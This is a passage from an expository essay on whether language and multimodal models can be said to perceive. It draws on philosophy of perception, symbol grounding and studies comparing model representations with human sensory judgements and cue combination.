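Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, did so in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Its line breaks missed the right place by 13.5 characters on average, in lines of up to 300. Removing the three main dimensions of the spiral made the errors much larger at every width they tested, while removing three random dimensions made almost no difference. They then trained the model to bring its spiral closer to an ideal one, without correcting its line breaks, and the average error fell to 7.3 characters. But when they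 copied the improved spiral into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. So the model relies on the spiral, but the training must also have improved something else.

It is less clear how far the finding extends to other features of text. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined three open models and found a simple one-dimensional arrangement for table columns and for how deeply brackets are nested. Code indentation took two or three dimensions. The sizes of numbers had no orderly arrangement, although probes could partly recover them. Bassi and Tomar did not test whether the models' output depends on any of these representations.

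### Whether the model perceives the line

Gurnee and colleagues think it is "perhaps more evocative" to describe the early layers as perceiving the text than as decoding it. The working definition of perception supports this description. The model uses a signal from the current line to form a state about the line's length, and that state can be wrong, as the "@@" illusion shows. The model also shows something like perceptual constancy, because 42 characters can arrive as six long words or ten short ones and the model ends up near the same point on its curve.

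A word processor wraps lines without error, and nobody thinks it sees the margin, but it receives the characters themselves and only has to count them. The model has to work out a property that its tokens do not display, which is closer to what Burge means by going beyond the stimulation. On Burge's view, the model may fail to meet the other half of his definition, which requires an individual that does the perceiving. The digital thermometer with the sunlight correction raised the same difficulty.

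When a model counts the characters in a line, it measures a property of the message, not of something in the world like the height of a kettle across the room. Since the message is the model's whole input, one could compare the model to an eye that measures its own retinal image. I think the comparison is slightly inexact, because the network receives tokens rather than characters. The model's accuracy also doesn't depend on whether the message is true, so it would judge the length of "The kettle is whistling" equally well if the cook were lying and had no kettle.

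### Symbol grounding and Yetman's argument

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything, a question known as the symbol grounding problem. As Xie and Alanwar recount, he compared a system that defines its symbols only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to more words, never to the things they refer to. Harnad concluded that at least some symbols must get their meaning from the senses. Many critics of language models have argued that a system trained only on text cannot solve this problem.

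Yetman (2025), in *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, replies that text could serve the function these critics reserve for the senses. Perception begins with receptivity to a signal, such as light, pressure waves in the air or airborne chemicals. The signal carries information about the thing perceived but is distinct from it. For example, light from a kettle carries information about the kettle, which a creature receptive to light can extract with further processing. Yetman adds the premises that text written by people carries enough information about the world to be such a signal for a suitably receptive agent, and that recent language models are such agents. Yetman concludes that a system can ground its symbols without images or sound.

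The premise about text is plausible for text in bulk. People write "hot" near "kettle" partly because kettles are hot, and billions of such sentences contain a great deal of information about kettles. But the model stored that knowledge during training. Its only information about the particular kettle in the cook's kitchen is her sentence, which contains only the little she chose to include.

The line-break study gives the premise about language models some experimental support, because it shows that a model can be receptive to properties of text that are not explicit in its tokens. It doesn't show that models extract information about the world from text. Testing that requires looking at what they learn about things like colour and touch.

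Yetman explicitly denies that the two premises make language models perceivers. This is right, because perception requires more than receptivity. Photographic film, for example, is receptive to light but sees nothing. It is less clear that the premises are enough for grounding. Critics who think that symbols must be grounded in actual perception will say that receptivity to a signal is not enough for meaning either, so Yetman needs a further premise to answer them.

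Xie and Alanwar cite researchers who question the grounding problem itself. Pavlick considers the objection premature until researchers have described what the models' representations are like, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model can refer to things in the world without having a body. Xie and Alanwar partly agree with Harnad. They write that a model without sensors has entries whose content is "inferred from their neighbors rather than perceived".

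### A thinker that has only language

Chalmers asks what a mind without senses could think. He starts with the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna's thought experiment of the floating man, who comes into existence fully formed, suspended in still air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, so that he senses nothing. Avicenna held that the man would still know that he exists. Chalmers goes further and imagines a "pure thinker" that has never been able to sense anything and cannot form mental images. He sees no good reason why it could not do arithmetic, think "I exist", or wonder whether something outside itself causes its thoughts.

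A language model isn't a pure thinker in this sense, because it has input. It most resembles what Chalmers calls a pure thinker/talker, which also understands and produces language but does not see, hear or feel the words. He does not claim that actual language models are pure thinker/talkers, since he would have to show that they think.

The thinker/talker can learn much more than the pure thinker. It can notice patterns in the messages it receives, form theories about what produces them, and learn scientific laws from other people. Like most people who think about Barack Obama, it has never met him, but it can still think about him because its use of his name traces back through other speakers to him.

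The thinker/talker would still not fully grasp some things. Like a colour scientist who had spent her life in a black-and-white room, it could use the word "red" knowledgeably but would lack the concept that people get from seeing red. Chalmers says the same of concepts of bodily action and, more tentatively, of concepts of space. The thinker/talker also could not pick something out as "that one" by perceiving it. If someone says "That person is hungry", it can reply about "that person" only by relying on the speaker, who can see the person.

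This last limit bears most directly on perception. Someone who sees a kettle can think of it as "that kettle" before she knows anything else about it, and can then look to find out more. A thinker/talker can think of it only as the kettle the cook mentioned. If there were two kettles and the cook did not say which she meant, the thinker/talker could not work it out by thinking.

Whether the thinker/talker has a sense depends on the definition. Text is input, so it counts under Chalmers's rule that any one of his three strands is enough. If a sense needs a rich sort of experience or an analog format, text arguably does not qualify. Chalmers also points out that an image file is a string of numbers, which software can turn into text without loss. If a text-only model processed that text as well as a multimodal model processes the picture, it would be strange to say that only one of them senses.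 He tentatively concludes that the text-only model might be sensing too. If he is right, the important difference is what the text records, since a transcribed photograph contains far more than the cook's sentence about the same scene.

### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get round the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, because the people who wrote the training text had already solved it. Their diagram has two routes from a person's question to a set of claims about the world. On one, the person consults texts and interprets them, and on the other, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. Another arrow, for experience, leads straight from people to the world, and the model's route does not include it.

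Floridi and colleagues agree that regularities in text mirror the world's structure, which is most of what Yetman's first premise needs. They object that the model only inherits this structure, because it detects patterns in how people describe things and has no independent way to check those patterns.

Their definition of hallucination shows what they mean. For a person in situation h, a model's answer is sound if

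P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

that is, if every claim in the answer is one that a well-informed person could have drawn from reliable texts. Anything outside that set is a hallucination. They point out that a sound answer can still be false, because reliable texts can be wrong. This is a sensible test for something that reports what people have written. A perceiver has to meet a different one. If every book says that the kettle is on the shelf and it is actually on the stove, someone who looks and sees it on the stove is right.

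Floridi and colleagues' argument is less convincing when they extend it to cameras and other sensors. They count an image file as one more representation made by people, and the output of a software tool as further content to consult. But a camera can record a crack in a tile that nobody has noticed, so the model cannot be getting that information from a person who has already perceived it. If the objection is that the model receives only an encoding, it applies equally to the brain, which receives nerve signals. Floridi and colleagues answer that human perception is experiential and a machine's processing is not, which makes their argument depend on whether the machine is conscious.

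### Being told and seeing

Philosophers call what people learn from others' words testimony. Most human knowledge of distant places and past events comes from it, so it is not a second-rate source of knowledge. But it differs from seeing because it depends on the speaker being right. If the cook mistakes a radio for the kettle, the model that relies on her message is wrong too, however well it understood her.

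The philosopher Kendall Walton described this difference in *Transparent Pictures* (1984). An explorer who hallucinates a dinosaur may draw one, but his photographs won't show it. A photograph's content depends on the scene, regardless of what the photographer believes, whereas the content of a drawing or description depends on its maker's beliefs.

Walton then imagined a machine that responds to light by printing descriptions. The descriptions don't depend on anyone's beliefs about the scene, yet he denied that people who read them would see the scene, because readers and viewers make different kinds of mistakes. Someone looking at a house may mistake it for a barn, because houses resemble barns, while a reader is more likely to mistake "house" for "hearse", because the words resemble each other. This suggests examining whether the errors of a model that gets its information as text come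 from similarities between things or between words.

### From a novel to a movable thermometer

Suppose a text-only model receives four kinds of text about temperature. The first is a novel in which a gardener finds frost in the greenhouse. The second is yesterday's weather report, which gives a low of 2 degrees for the town. The third is the current reading from a thermometer in a real greenhouse, which enters the model's context every ten seconds as a line such as "11.4". The fourth is the same stream of readings, but now the thermometer is on a rail and the model can move it by writing a command.

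| Account | Where perception begins | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Working definition | Live feed | The signal comes from the greenhouse and concerns its present state |
| Chalmers, if one strand is enough | Novel, as sensing | Any text is input from outside |
| Yetman | Left open | Text may be a signal, but receptivity to it is not yet perception |
| Burge | Live feed at the earliest | The model needs a constancy and must itself have the resulting state |
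| Block | Possibly never | Digits are not iconic, though the network might convert them |
| O'Regan and Noë | Movable thermometer | The input has to change in lawful ways with the perceiver's movements |
| Floridi and colleagues | Never | Readings are further content, and the model has no experience |
| Traditional thesis | Unknown | It depends on whether the model is conscious |

The novel is about no actual greenhouse, so a state based on it has nothing present to be right or wrong about. Chalmers's broad rule counts it, but even then the model senses text, not frost. The weather report concerns real air, but air that has since warmed or cooled. It gives the model an expectation about this morning, and perceiving would be what corrects that expectation. (Starlight is far older than any weather report, so the word "now" in the working definition needs some slack.)

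The live feed changes the case more than anything else in the series. No one writes the readings, so they don't depend on anyone's beliefs about the greenhouse. If the heater fails at night, the readings fall even if everyone is asleep. The feed is therefore text but not testimony in the ordinary sense, and it is a better candidate for a perceptual signal than anything a person could type. It also falls outside Yetman's premise, which is about text that people write.

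Burge would ask what the model does with the numbers. Suppose the air is at 18 degrees, but sunlight heats the thermometer to 31. The feed also includes the brightness of the light, and the model correctly estimates the air temperature as 18. This looks like thought if the model writes out an argument about sunlight to get there, but more like perceptual constancy if the correction happens within a single forward pass, as automatically as the counting of characters.

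For Block, the format matters. A row of digits resembles the camera output of the robot that he says thinks without perceiving. But the line-break study shows that a network can turn discrete tokens into a graded representation in which similar quantities lie close together. Bassi and Tomar found no such order for the sizes of numbers. Their result doesn't settle the matter for the models they studied, because they sorted numbers only by powers of ten, which would put 11 and 31 degrees in the same class. Walton's point about mistakes offers a better test. The readings 9.9 and 10.0 are almost the same temperature but look quite different as text, while 10.0 and 40.0 differ by a single digit. A model that tends to confuse 10.0 with 40.0 is mixing up readings that look alike as text, as a reader might.

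With the thermometer on a rail, the model can test explanations that the fixed feed leaves open. Suppose the reading jumps from 18 to 31. The sun may have reached the instrument, or the whole greenhouse may be overheating. The model moves the thermometer two metres into the shade and the reading drops to 18, then moves it back and the reading returns to 31. The model now has evidence that the heat is confined to one spot, much as Condillac's statue learned by moving its hand that the table was not part of itself. A thermostat would turn off the heating at 31 degrees in either case.

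## What text alone teaches a model about the sensory world

A text-only model has stored knowledge about heat, frost, colours, sounds and tastes because people have written about them. This knowledge is not perception of anything present, but it bears on the claim that models without senses must have a poor grasp of the sensory world. Researchers have tested that claim by measuring how closely a model's knowledge matches what people report.

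### How to compare a model with people

The simplest method is to collect similarity ratings. Suppose that people rate how alike three colours look, from 0 to 1, and that two language models rate the same pairs. These numbers are made up:

| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Red and blue | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Orange and blue | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

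Model A's numbers differ from people's, but it puts the pairs in the same order. Model B rates red and blue as the most alike, perhaps because both are common words that turn up in similar sentences. Kendall's τ (tau) measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of comparisons between two pairs on which the rankings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total. Model A's ranking agrees with people's on all three comparisons, so its τ is 1. Model B's disagrees on one, so its τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A random ranking of three pairs would match people's perfectly one time in six, so real experiments need more colours, such as eighteen, which give 153 pairs.

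Researchers can also skip the ratings and use a network's vectors for the words "red", "orange" and "blue". The similarities between these vectors form a geometry, which researchers can compare with the geometry of human judgements in the same way. This is called representational similarity analysis. A cruder measure compares only nearest neighbours. In the human ratings, the nearest colour to red is orange, and the nearest colour to both orange and blue is red. Model B matches the human ratings for orange and blue but not for red, so it scores 2/3.

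Researchers can also train a probe to recover a colour's actual coordinates from its vector. A flexible probe may memorise the answers, so careful researchers also train one on shuffled colours and count as evidence only how much better the first probe does.

### Colours, directions and tones

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used representational similarity analysis and probes. They located 18 English colour terms in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours matches how different they look to people. They placed the terms in simple sentences and extracted the terms' vectors from BERT and two similar networks, which had learned from text by restoring missing words or spotting replaced ones.

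The two geometries were only modestly related. In BERT's best layer, τ was about 0.25, and it was no longer significant when the colours were shuffled. The match came mainly from broad groups (violet was close to purple and pink and far from olive), and the order within a group did not match consistently. The probes did much better, explaining about 75 percentage points more of the variation in colour than they did with shuffled colours. But probes trained on counts of which words occur near each other also beat their shuffled versions by 70 to 72 points, so much of what the probes found was available from word counts alone.

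Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, asked whether a model could connect such knowledge to something outside ordinary text. They gave GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, small grids of zeros with a single 1, each labelled with a direction such as "north" or "east". Then they tested it on directions they had left out. In a colour version, they gave the model the numerical codes of basic colours and shades of red, then asked it to name other colours, such as navy blue, from their codes.

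GPT-3 might have memorised these codes from web pages, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the worlds. Someone who is told that east is north will conclude that west is south, because she knows how the directions are related. GPT-3 behaved similarly. It named 30 per cent of the left-out compass directions correctly in the true world and 29 per cent in rotated ones, but only 8 per cent when the labels were random. Guessing among the eight directions would give 13 per cent. For colours, it scored 23 per cent in the true world, 21 per cent in rotated ones and 11 per cent with random labels. GPT-3 was usually wrong, but it did about equally well in worlds it could not have memorised. The much smaller GPT-2 models did little better than guessing.

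In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) collected similarity ratings from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Four of the six modalities (pitch, loudness, consonants and timbre) belong to hearing, and the other two are colour and taste. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples. The best correlations with people's ratings were 0.92 for pitch and 0.89 for both loudness and colour. They were lower for consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and timbre (0.42), though people also disagree about consonants. When the human ratings of consonants were split in half, the halves correlated at only 0.46.

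To Western listeners, two notes an octave (12 semitones) apart sound more alike than notes slightly closer together, and the models' similarity ratings showed the same jump at exactly that interval. But a model can learn this from a book on music theory, and when asked to explain its ratings, GPT-4 mentioned octaves and frequency ratios. The colours were given as hex codes, which state the amounts of red, green and blue, so the input itself contained some information about how similar the colours were. The experiment shows that text holds enough information to predict many sensory judgements, but not that a model arrives at them as a listener or viewer does.

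### Ratings of 4,442 words

The most thorough comparison, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), uses two large collections of human ratings. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on scales such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word stands for through each of six senses (the usual five plus sensation inside the body) and through actions with five parts of the body. "Flower", for example, has one rating for smell and another for actions with the torso. The two collections have 4,442 words in common.

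Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, which had trained only on text, and to GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, which had also trained on images. They kept close to the instructions the human raters had received, but had to adapt some of them. For example, when asked how much "you" experience something, the GPT models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked about "human beings" instead.

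The models' ratings came closest to people's on scales that don't cover the senses or movement. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), a preprint, reports that ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each correlated with people's at 0.90 or more for how pleasant a word is. For actions with the foot or leg, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4. For sight, it was 0.27 and 0.76, respectively.

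Averages can hide how much people differ, so Xu and colleagues also checked whether a model resembled an individual person less than another person did. On the non-sensory scales, the model was not detectably less similar in 16 of 28 comparisons (four models on seven scales). The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six of these involved GPT-4, and none involved either text-only model.

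A third analysis treated each word as a point whose coordinates were its ratings. "Pasta" and "roses" both score highly for smell, but pasta is closer to noodles once sight and taste are included. For the GPT models, the arrangement of these points matched people's almost as well for the senses as for the non-sensory scales, but much worse for movement. For Google's models, the match was much worse for both the senses and movement, with no clear difference between the two. So the steady decline that Xu and colleagues emphasise, from abstract features to sensory ones to movement, does not hold for every model.

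They offer two explanations for the weakness on movement. Learning about movement may require a body, or people may seldom write about it, since they rarely mention things like using their legs to get to the fridge. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, the gap reflects what people write down rather than what a mind without a body can learn.

One check in the same study complicates the argument that models need sensory input. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on the scales most closely tied to sight, which suggests that its training on images helped. But the study also reports that DeepSeek-V3, a newer text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so better training on text can apparently close much of the same gap. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) likewise found that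 larger models' ratings were closer to people's. The ratings from all four models it tested still differed from people's more than people's differed from one another, and GPT-4 did better than the later GPT-4o, which also takes images.

### Telling a model to see or hear

These studies mostly treat what a model has learned as fixed. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, tested whether an instruction could bring out more of it. They gave captions of pictures and sounds to Qwen3, a family of text-only models from Alibaba, and told the model to imagine seeing or hearing what each caption described. They gave the pictures to a vision network trained only on images, and the sounds to an audio network trained only on sounds. They then counted how many of each caption's nearest neighbours in the language model matched those of its picture or sound in the other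 networks.

Asking the model to "see" moved its representations closer to the vision network's and further from the audio network's, and asking it to "hear" did the reverse. This happened only when the model wrote a continuation of about 128 tokens and the researchers averaged its activity over that text. The instruction made the match worse in a single forward pass over the caption.

One caption was about *nasi goreng Pattaya*, fried rice wrapped in an omelette. Without an instruction, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. When told to see the dish, the model wrote about rice, omelette and sauce, and the caption's neighbours were other plates of food.

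The effect depended on what the model wrote. When Wang and colleagues had the text rewritten without sensory words, the match with the vision and audio networks fell. Adding ten random visual words to each caption also lowered it, so the details had to suit the scene. The instruction to "see" a caption could also make the match worse. This happened with a caption for a map of Suess, a place on Mars, where the model produced speculation about Narnia and Dr. Seuss.

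The paper's title overstates its results. The model wrote a description from its stored knowledge of what such dishes look like, then processed that description, without ever receiving the picture. In a person this would be closer to imagining the dish than to seeing it. If this particular omelette was burnt, the description would not show it. Such descriptions can still be useful. A model answering yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone was right 67.1 per cent of the time when told to imagine seeing the scene, and 64.8 per cent otherwise.

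### People who have never seen

People born blind also learn about colour and sight largely from what others say. In *Language captures rich information about perceptibility*, Akshi, Pernell and colleagues asked sighted adults, adults blind from birth, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how likely someone would be to see or hear something. The situations varied in whether the object was next to the observer, across the street or a block away, and in whether the observer glanced or stared. Blind and sighted people gave very similar answers, and both models' answers correlated highly with theirs. GPT-4's answers also varied with size, distance and time much as people's did, but both models underestimated how much people can perceive.

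*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* concludes that people born blind work out what things look like by reasoning about what they are for, not just by repeating what they have heard. In the study, 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people estimated how many colours various objects have. Bright colours help a fairytale book or fruit sweets serve their purpose, but are irrelevant or distracting in an instruction manual or on painkillers. Language models might do something similar, in which case their knowledge of appearances would go beyond other people's descriptions.

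The comparison has limits, because blind people learn about distance and size from touch, hearing and moving around, and a text-only model does not. But it shows why a model's match with human ratings isn't evidence that the model sees. A woman blind from birth may judge correctly that people can see a parked car from across the street, though she can't see it herself. A poor match wouldn't show that a system lacks perception either, since an animal can see very well without being able to answer questions about sight.

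### Do text and images lead to the same representation?

If a model can learn the arrangement of colours from text, perhaps all sufficiently capable networks come to represent the world in the same way, whatever data they learn from. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. On this hypothesis, images and text are different shadows of one reality, and networks trained on either increasingly learn to represent that reality.

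Their mathematical argument begins with an idealised world of separate events. Some networks learn to give two things similar vectors if they occur together more often than chance would predict. For such a network, the similarity of a and b approaches

log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

up to a constant. Suppose that one scene in a hundred contains a kettle, one in a hundred contains steam, and one in a thousand contains both. The fraction is 0.001/(0.01 × 0.01) = 10. If every photograph and every description recorded both things faithfully, a network trained on photographs and one trained on descriptions would arrive at the same 10, and so at the same geometry.

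The argument requires each kind of data to preserve everything about the event, but real descriptions don't. People tend to leave out the obvious. Suppose they always mention kettles, but mention steam from a kettle only one time in five and all other steam every time. The fraction in text then falls to 0.0002/(0.01 × 0.0092), or about 2.2, while in photographs it is still 10. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and ask how language could convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

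Huh and colleagues also had experimental evidence. When they arranged colours by how often they occur together in small photographs, the arrangement roughly matched that of colour words in text. They also took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision network with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. The neighbours overlapped more when the language model was better at predicting text. But the highest overlap was only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether that was a strong match or a weak one.

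Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that language and vision networks match in broad categories but not in finer distinctions. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be whatever other vehicle happens to be there, so two networks can give the same result because the set contains nothing closer. In a much larger set, the nearest neighbour may be another car in the same pose for a vision network, and a caption about the same make of car in any pose for a language model. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million, the overlap between text and images among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data kept an overlap of at least 0.35 in the larger sets. The overlap between text and images did not fall when the neighbourhood grew with the set to cover about one per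 cent of it, which suggests that the broad categories still matched.

The match between language and vision networks stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words, and it remained well below the match between two vision networks. Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and images give rise to different, overlapping Umwelten. The networks' internal geometry suggests that text carries a good deal of information about the visible world, though not in fine detail. When Aru and colleagues limited a language model's Umwelt to keystrokes, they were describing its input, not this internal geometry.

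Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, those that did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning no longer matched vision networks more closely. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often describe little of the picture. When they used careful descriptions, the trend returned, and it persisted when they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Overlap rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks trained on the same kind of data. These results support the trend but not the stronger claim, because Herbst and colleagues also used sets of 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, which Koepke and colleagues had shown to be a coarse measure.

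Some of the remaining gap may come from the measurements. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that a single caption is a noisy record of a scene, which lowers the measured match, and that correcting for this noise changes which models score highest. Other corrections weaken the evidence for the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) adjusted the scores for the similarity that unrelated networks would show by chance. As models grew, their nearest neighbours still became more alike, but most of the apparent growth in overall similarity disappeared. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the logical point that sharing neighbours is a much weaker form of agreement than sharing a representation.

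Two philosophical criticisms question what even a close match would mean. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that text and image networks develop similar geometries but denies that they are converging on reality, because the events that make up reality are not themselves a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that determining what a network's states represent requires looking at the tasks the network uses them for, as well as what they correlate with in the world.

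A simpler limit bears on whether text-only models perceive. Even if a text-only model and a vision network arranged their representations of every kind of kettle in exactly the same way, only the vision network could get information about the cook's kettle from a photograph of it.

### Knowing about kettles and perceiving one

Five differences separate a model's stored knowledge of kettles from what the cook perceives when she looks at hers.

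The first difference is that the model's knowledge comes from what people have written, while the cook's comes from light that the kettle reflects. For training data as a whole, this is a matter of degree, because text on the web includes readings that instruments recorded without anyone looking. But for a particular kettle, the difference is all or nothing, because a signal from it either reaches the system or doesn't.

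Stored knowledge also differs from a percept in its relation to time. An observation can be more or less out of date, as yesterday's weather report is, but "kettles whistle when they boil" is a generalisation rather than an old observation of the cook's kettle.

Grain, the amount of detail in a description or perception, is a matter of degree. "A red kettle" leaves out the exact red, the dent in the lid and the angle of the spout. A longer description restores some of this, and a cook who glimpses the kettle in bad light may get less detail than a good description would give.

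Format, too, is mostly a matter of degree. Although words are discrete, the vectors inside a network are graded, and in Abdou and colleagues' experiment the vectors for similar colours tended to lie near each other. This arrangement has a little of the picture-like order that Block requires of perception. But it covered only 18 colour words, whereas someone looking at paint samples can distinguish shades she has no word for.

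The last difference is whether the thing itself can correct the state. If the cook expects the kettle to be hot and it is cold, she finds out by touching it. A model's weights are fixed while it is in use, so nothing that happens to the kettle changes them. Developers can retrain the model, so the speed of correction is a matter of degree, but retraining on text helps only if someone has written about the change. The cook can also type that the kettle is cold, but then the model has only her testimony. Someone born blind also has to learn the kettle's colour from other people, but she can feel for herself whether it is hot.

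## Models that take images, sound and video

A text-only model can receive only the cook's written report that her kettle is whistling, while a multimodal model can also receive a photograph of the kettle and a recording of the whistle. Premise (3) of the argument against language models is that they neither integrate several sources nor do so continuously. Whether they integrate these sources depends on how the network processes the photograph and the recording.

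### How a photograph becomes a row of vectors

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its amounts of red, green and blue. A vision encoder, a neural network for images, cuts the grid into square patches. In one common setting, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and each patch is a list of 588 numbers. The encoder turns each list into a vector, adds information about the patch's position, and passes all the vectors through layers of attention. The vector for a patch of grey metal can then include information from the patches around it, which may show a handle and a spout.

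Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, describe the next steps. An adapter, usually a small network, converts the encoder's vectors to the format that the language model uses for text tokens. The software then puts everything into one sequence,

E = [E_V, E_A, E_t],

where E_V stands for the vectors from the image, E_A for those from the sound and E_t for those from the typed question. The language model processes this sequence as it would a sentence and predicts the next piece of text. Sound goes through similar steps because the audio encoder works on a spectrogram, a chart of how loud a sound is at each pitch and moment. A steady whistle appears in it as a horizontal stripe, and the encoder cuts the chart into patches as if it were a picture.

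Video is a series of pictures, usually too many for a model to use them all. Ten minutes at 30 frames per second is 18,000 frames, or about 4.6 million vectors at 256 per frame. Sampling one frame per second reduces this to 153,600 vectors. According to *CAD* (2026), a paper on errors in models that take both sound and video, newer models interleave sound and video tokens along a shared timeline, so the click of a toaster is placed beside the frame in which the toast appears.

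Most developers build such systems from parts they have trained separately. They train the adapter to connect a finished vision encoder to a finished language model, and often adjust the language model as well. This saves a lot of computing, but the language model has already learned to rely on text. The alternative is to train one network on all modalities from the start. Meta's Chameleon (2024) turns each picture into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 8,192, and its network learned from sequences that mixed text and image tokens. This joins the modalities more closely, but the fixed vocabulary makes the picture input less finely graded.

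Vision encoders don't have to learn from language, though many ready-made ones learned by matching pictures to captions. Xie and Alanwar cite work in which encoders trained on images alone did as well as caption-trained ones, or better, at answering questions about pictures once connected to a language model, even when the pictures showed charts and text.

### Two cues about one thing

A network that receives its inputs in one shared sequence can combine them, but it may not. Even when it uses two inputs together, it isn't always integrating them in the sense of combining cues into one estimate. If the cook sends a photograph and asks what colour the kettle is, her question determines what to look for, and only the photograph is evidence of the colour.

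*TRIAD* (2026) tests models on questions that can be answered only by combining text, image and sound. Suppose the cook types "Turn off the one that's making that noise" and sends a picture of her appliances and a recording of a whistle. A model needs all three to pick out the kettle. But each input supplies a different part of the answer, so the model never has to decide how much to trust one against another. To test that, experimenters need two cues to the same property that disagree and vary in reliability, like the seen and felt heights of Ernst and Banks's bar.

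Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) gave nine models several such tasks in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*. In one, the model estimated the ratio between the lengths of two lines, shown as an image, as rows of typed characters, or as both. When the researchers blurred the image, many of the models relied on it less, though they had not been trained for the task.

A model that weights its cues sensibly should also be more accurate with two cues than with one. Llama-4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, did best with both text and image on all three tasks that allowed the comparison, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did so on two. Maverick's errors were even smaller than those of a weighted average of its text-only and image-only answers, so it must have combined the cues in a more complicated way. GPT-5 Mini did worse than its general ability would suggest. It worked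 out distances in a maze almost perfectly from a written description alone, but when it also received a picture, which was a worse cue, it gave the picture too much weight.

Xie and Alanwar varied the reliability of both cues. They asked six models where a marker lay on a ruled line. The image showed the marker as a blob of varying width, and a sentence gave its position as an exact value or a range. They calculated the ideal weights from each model's errors with one cue at a time, then measured how much the model's actual weights changed when the ideal weights changed. If the ideal weight for the image rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the model's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.4, for example, the slope is 0.5. All six models shifted in the right direction, with slopes ranging from 0.11 for Phi-4-multimodal to 0.82 for Qwen3-VL-32B, where 1 would be ideal.

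However, between 39 and 78 per cent of the answers, depending on the model, were the midpoint of the range in the sentence. A model with an average weight of 0.3 for the image may therefore have copied the text most of the time and read the image the rest of the time. A test of precision like Alais and Burr's would help to tell such switching from blending. When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler, the image was hard to read but still somewhat informative, and five of the six models almost stopped using the image.

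A study from October 2026 found clearer evidence of blending. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four open models 2,765 questions with a picture and a passage that supported different answers. In one example, the picture shows a blue sky and the passage describes a grey one. They blurred the pictures and replaced words in the passages at random, and measured the log-odds of the two answers, which is the logarithm of the probability of "grey" divided by the probability of "blue". Their rule is

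s = β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V + π_0.

Here e_T is how far the passage alone moves the log-odds, e_V is how far the picture alone moves them, and π_0 is the model's preference before it receives either. The weights β_T and β_V are the same for every question.

Suppose the passage alone moves the log-odds by 4 towards grey, the picture alone moves them by 2 towards blue, and the model has no prior preference. With weights of 0.6 for text and 1 for the picture, the total is 0.6 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 0.4, which gives "grey" a probability of about 60 per cent. "Grey" is more likely despite the text's lower weight because the passage is stronger evidence than the picture. If blurring the picture halves its evidence, the probability of "grey" rises to about 80 per cent.

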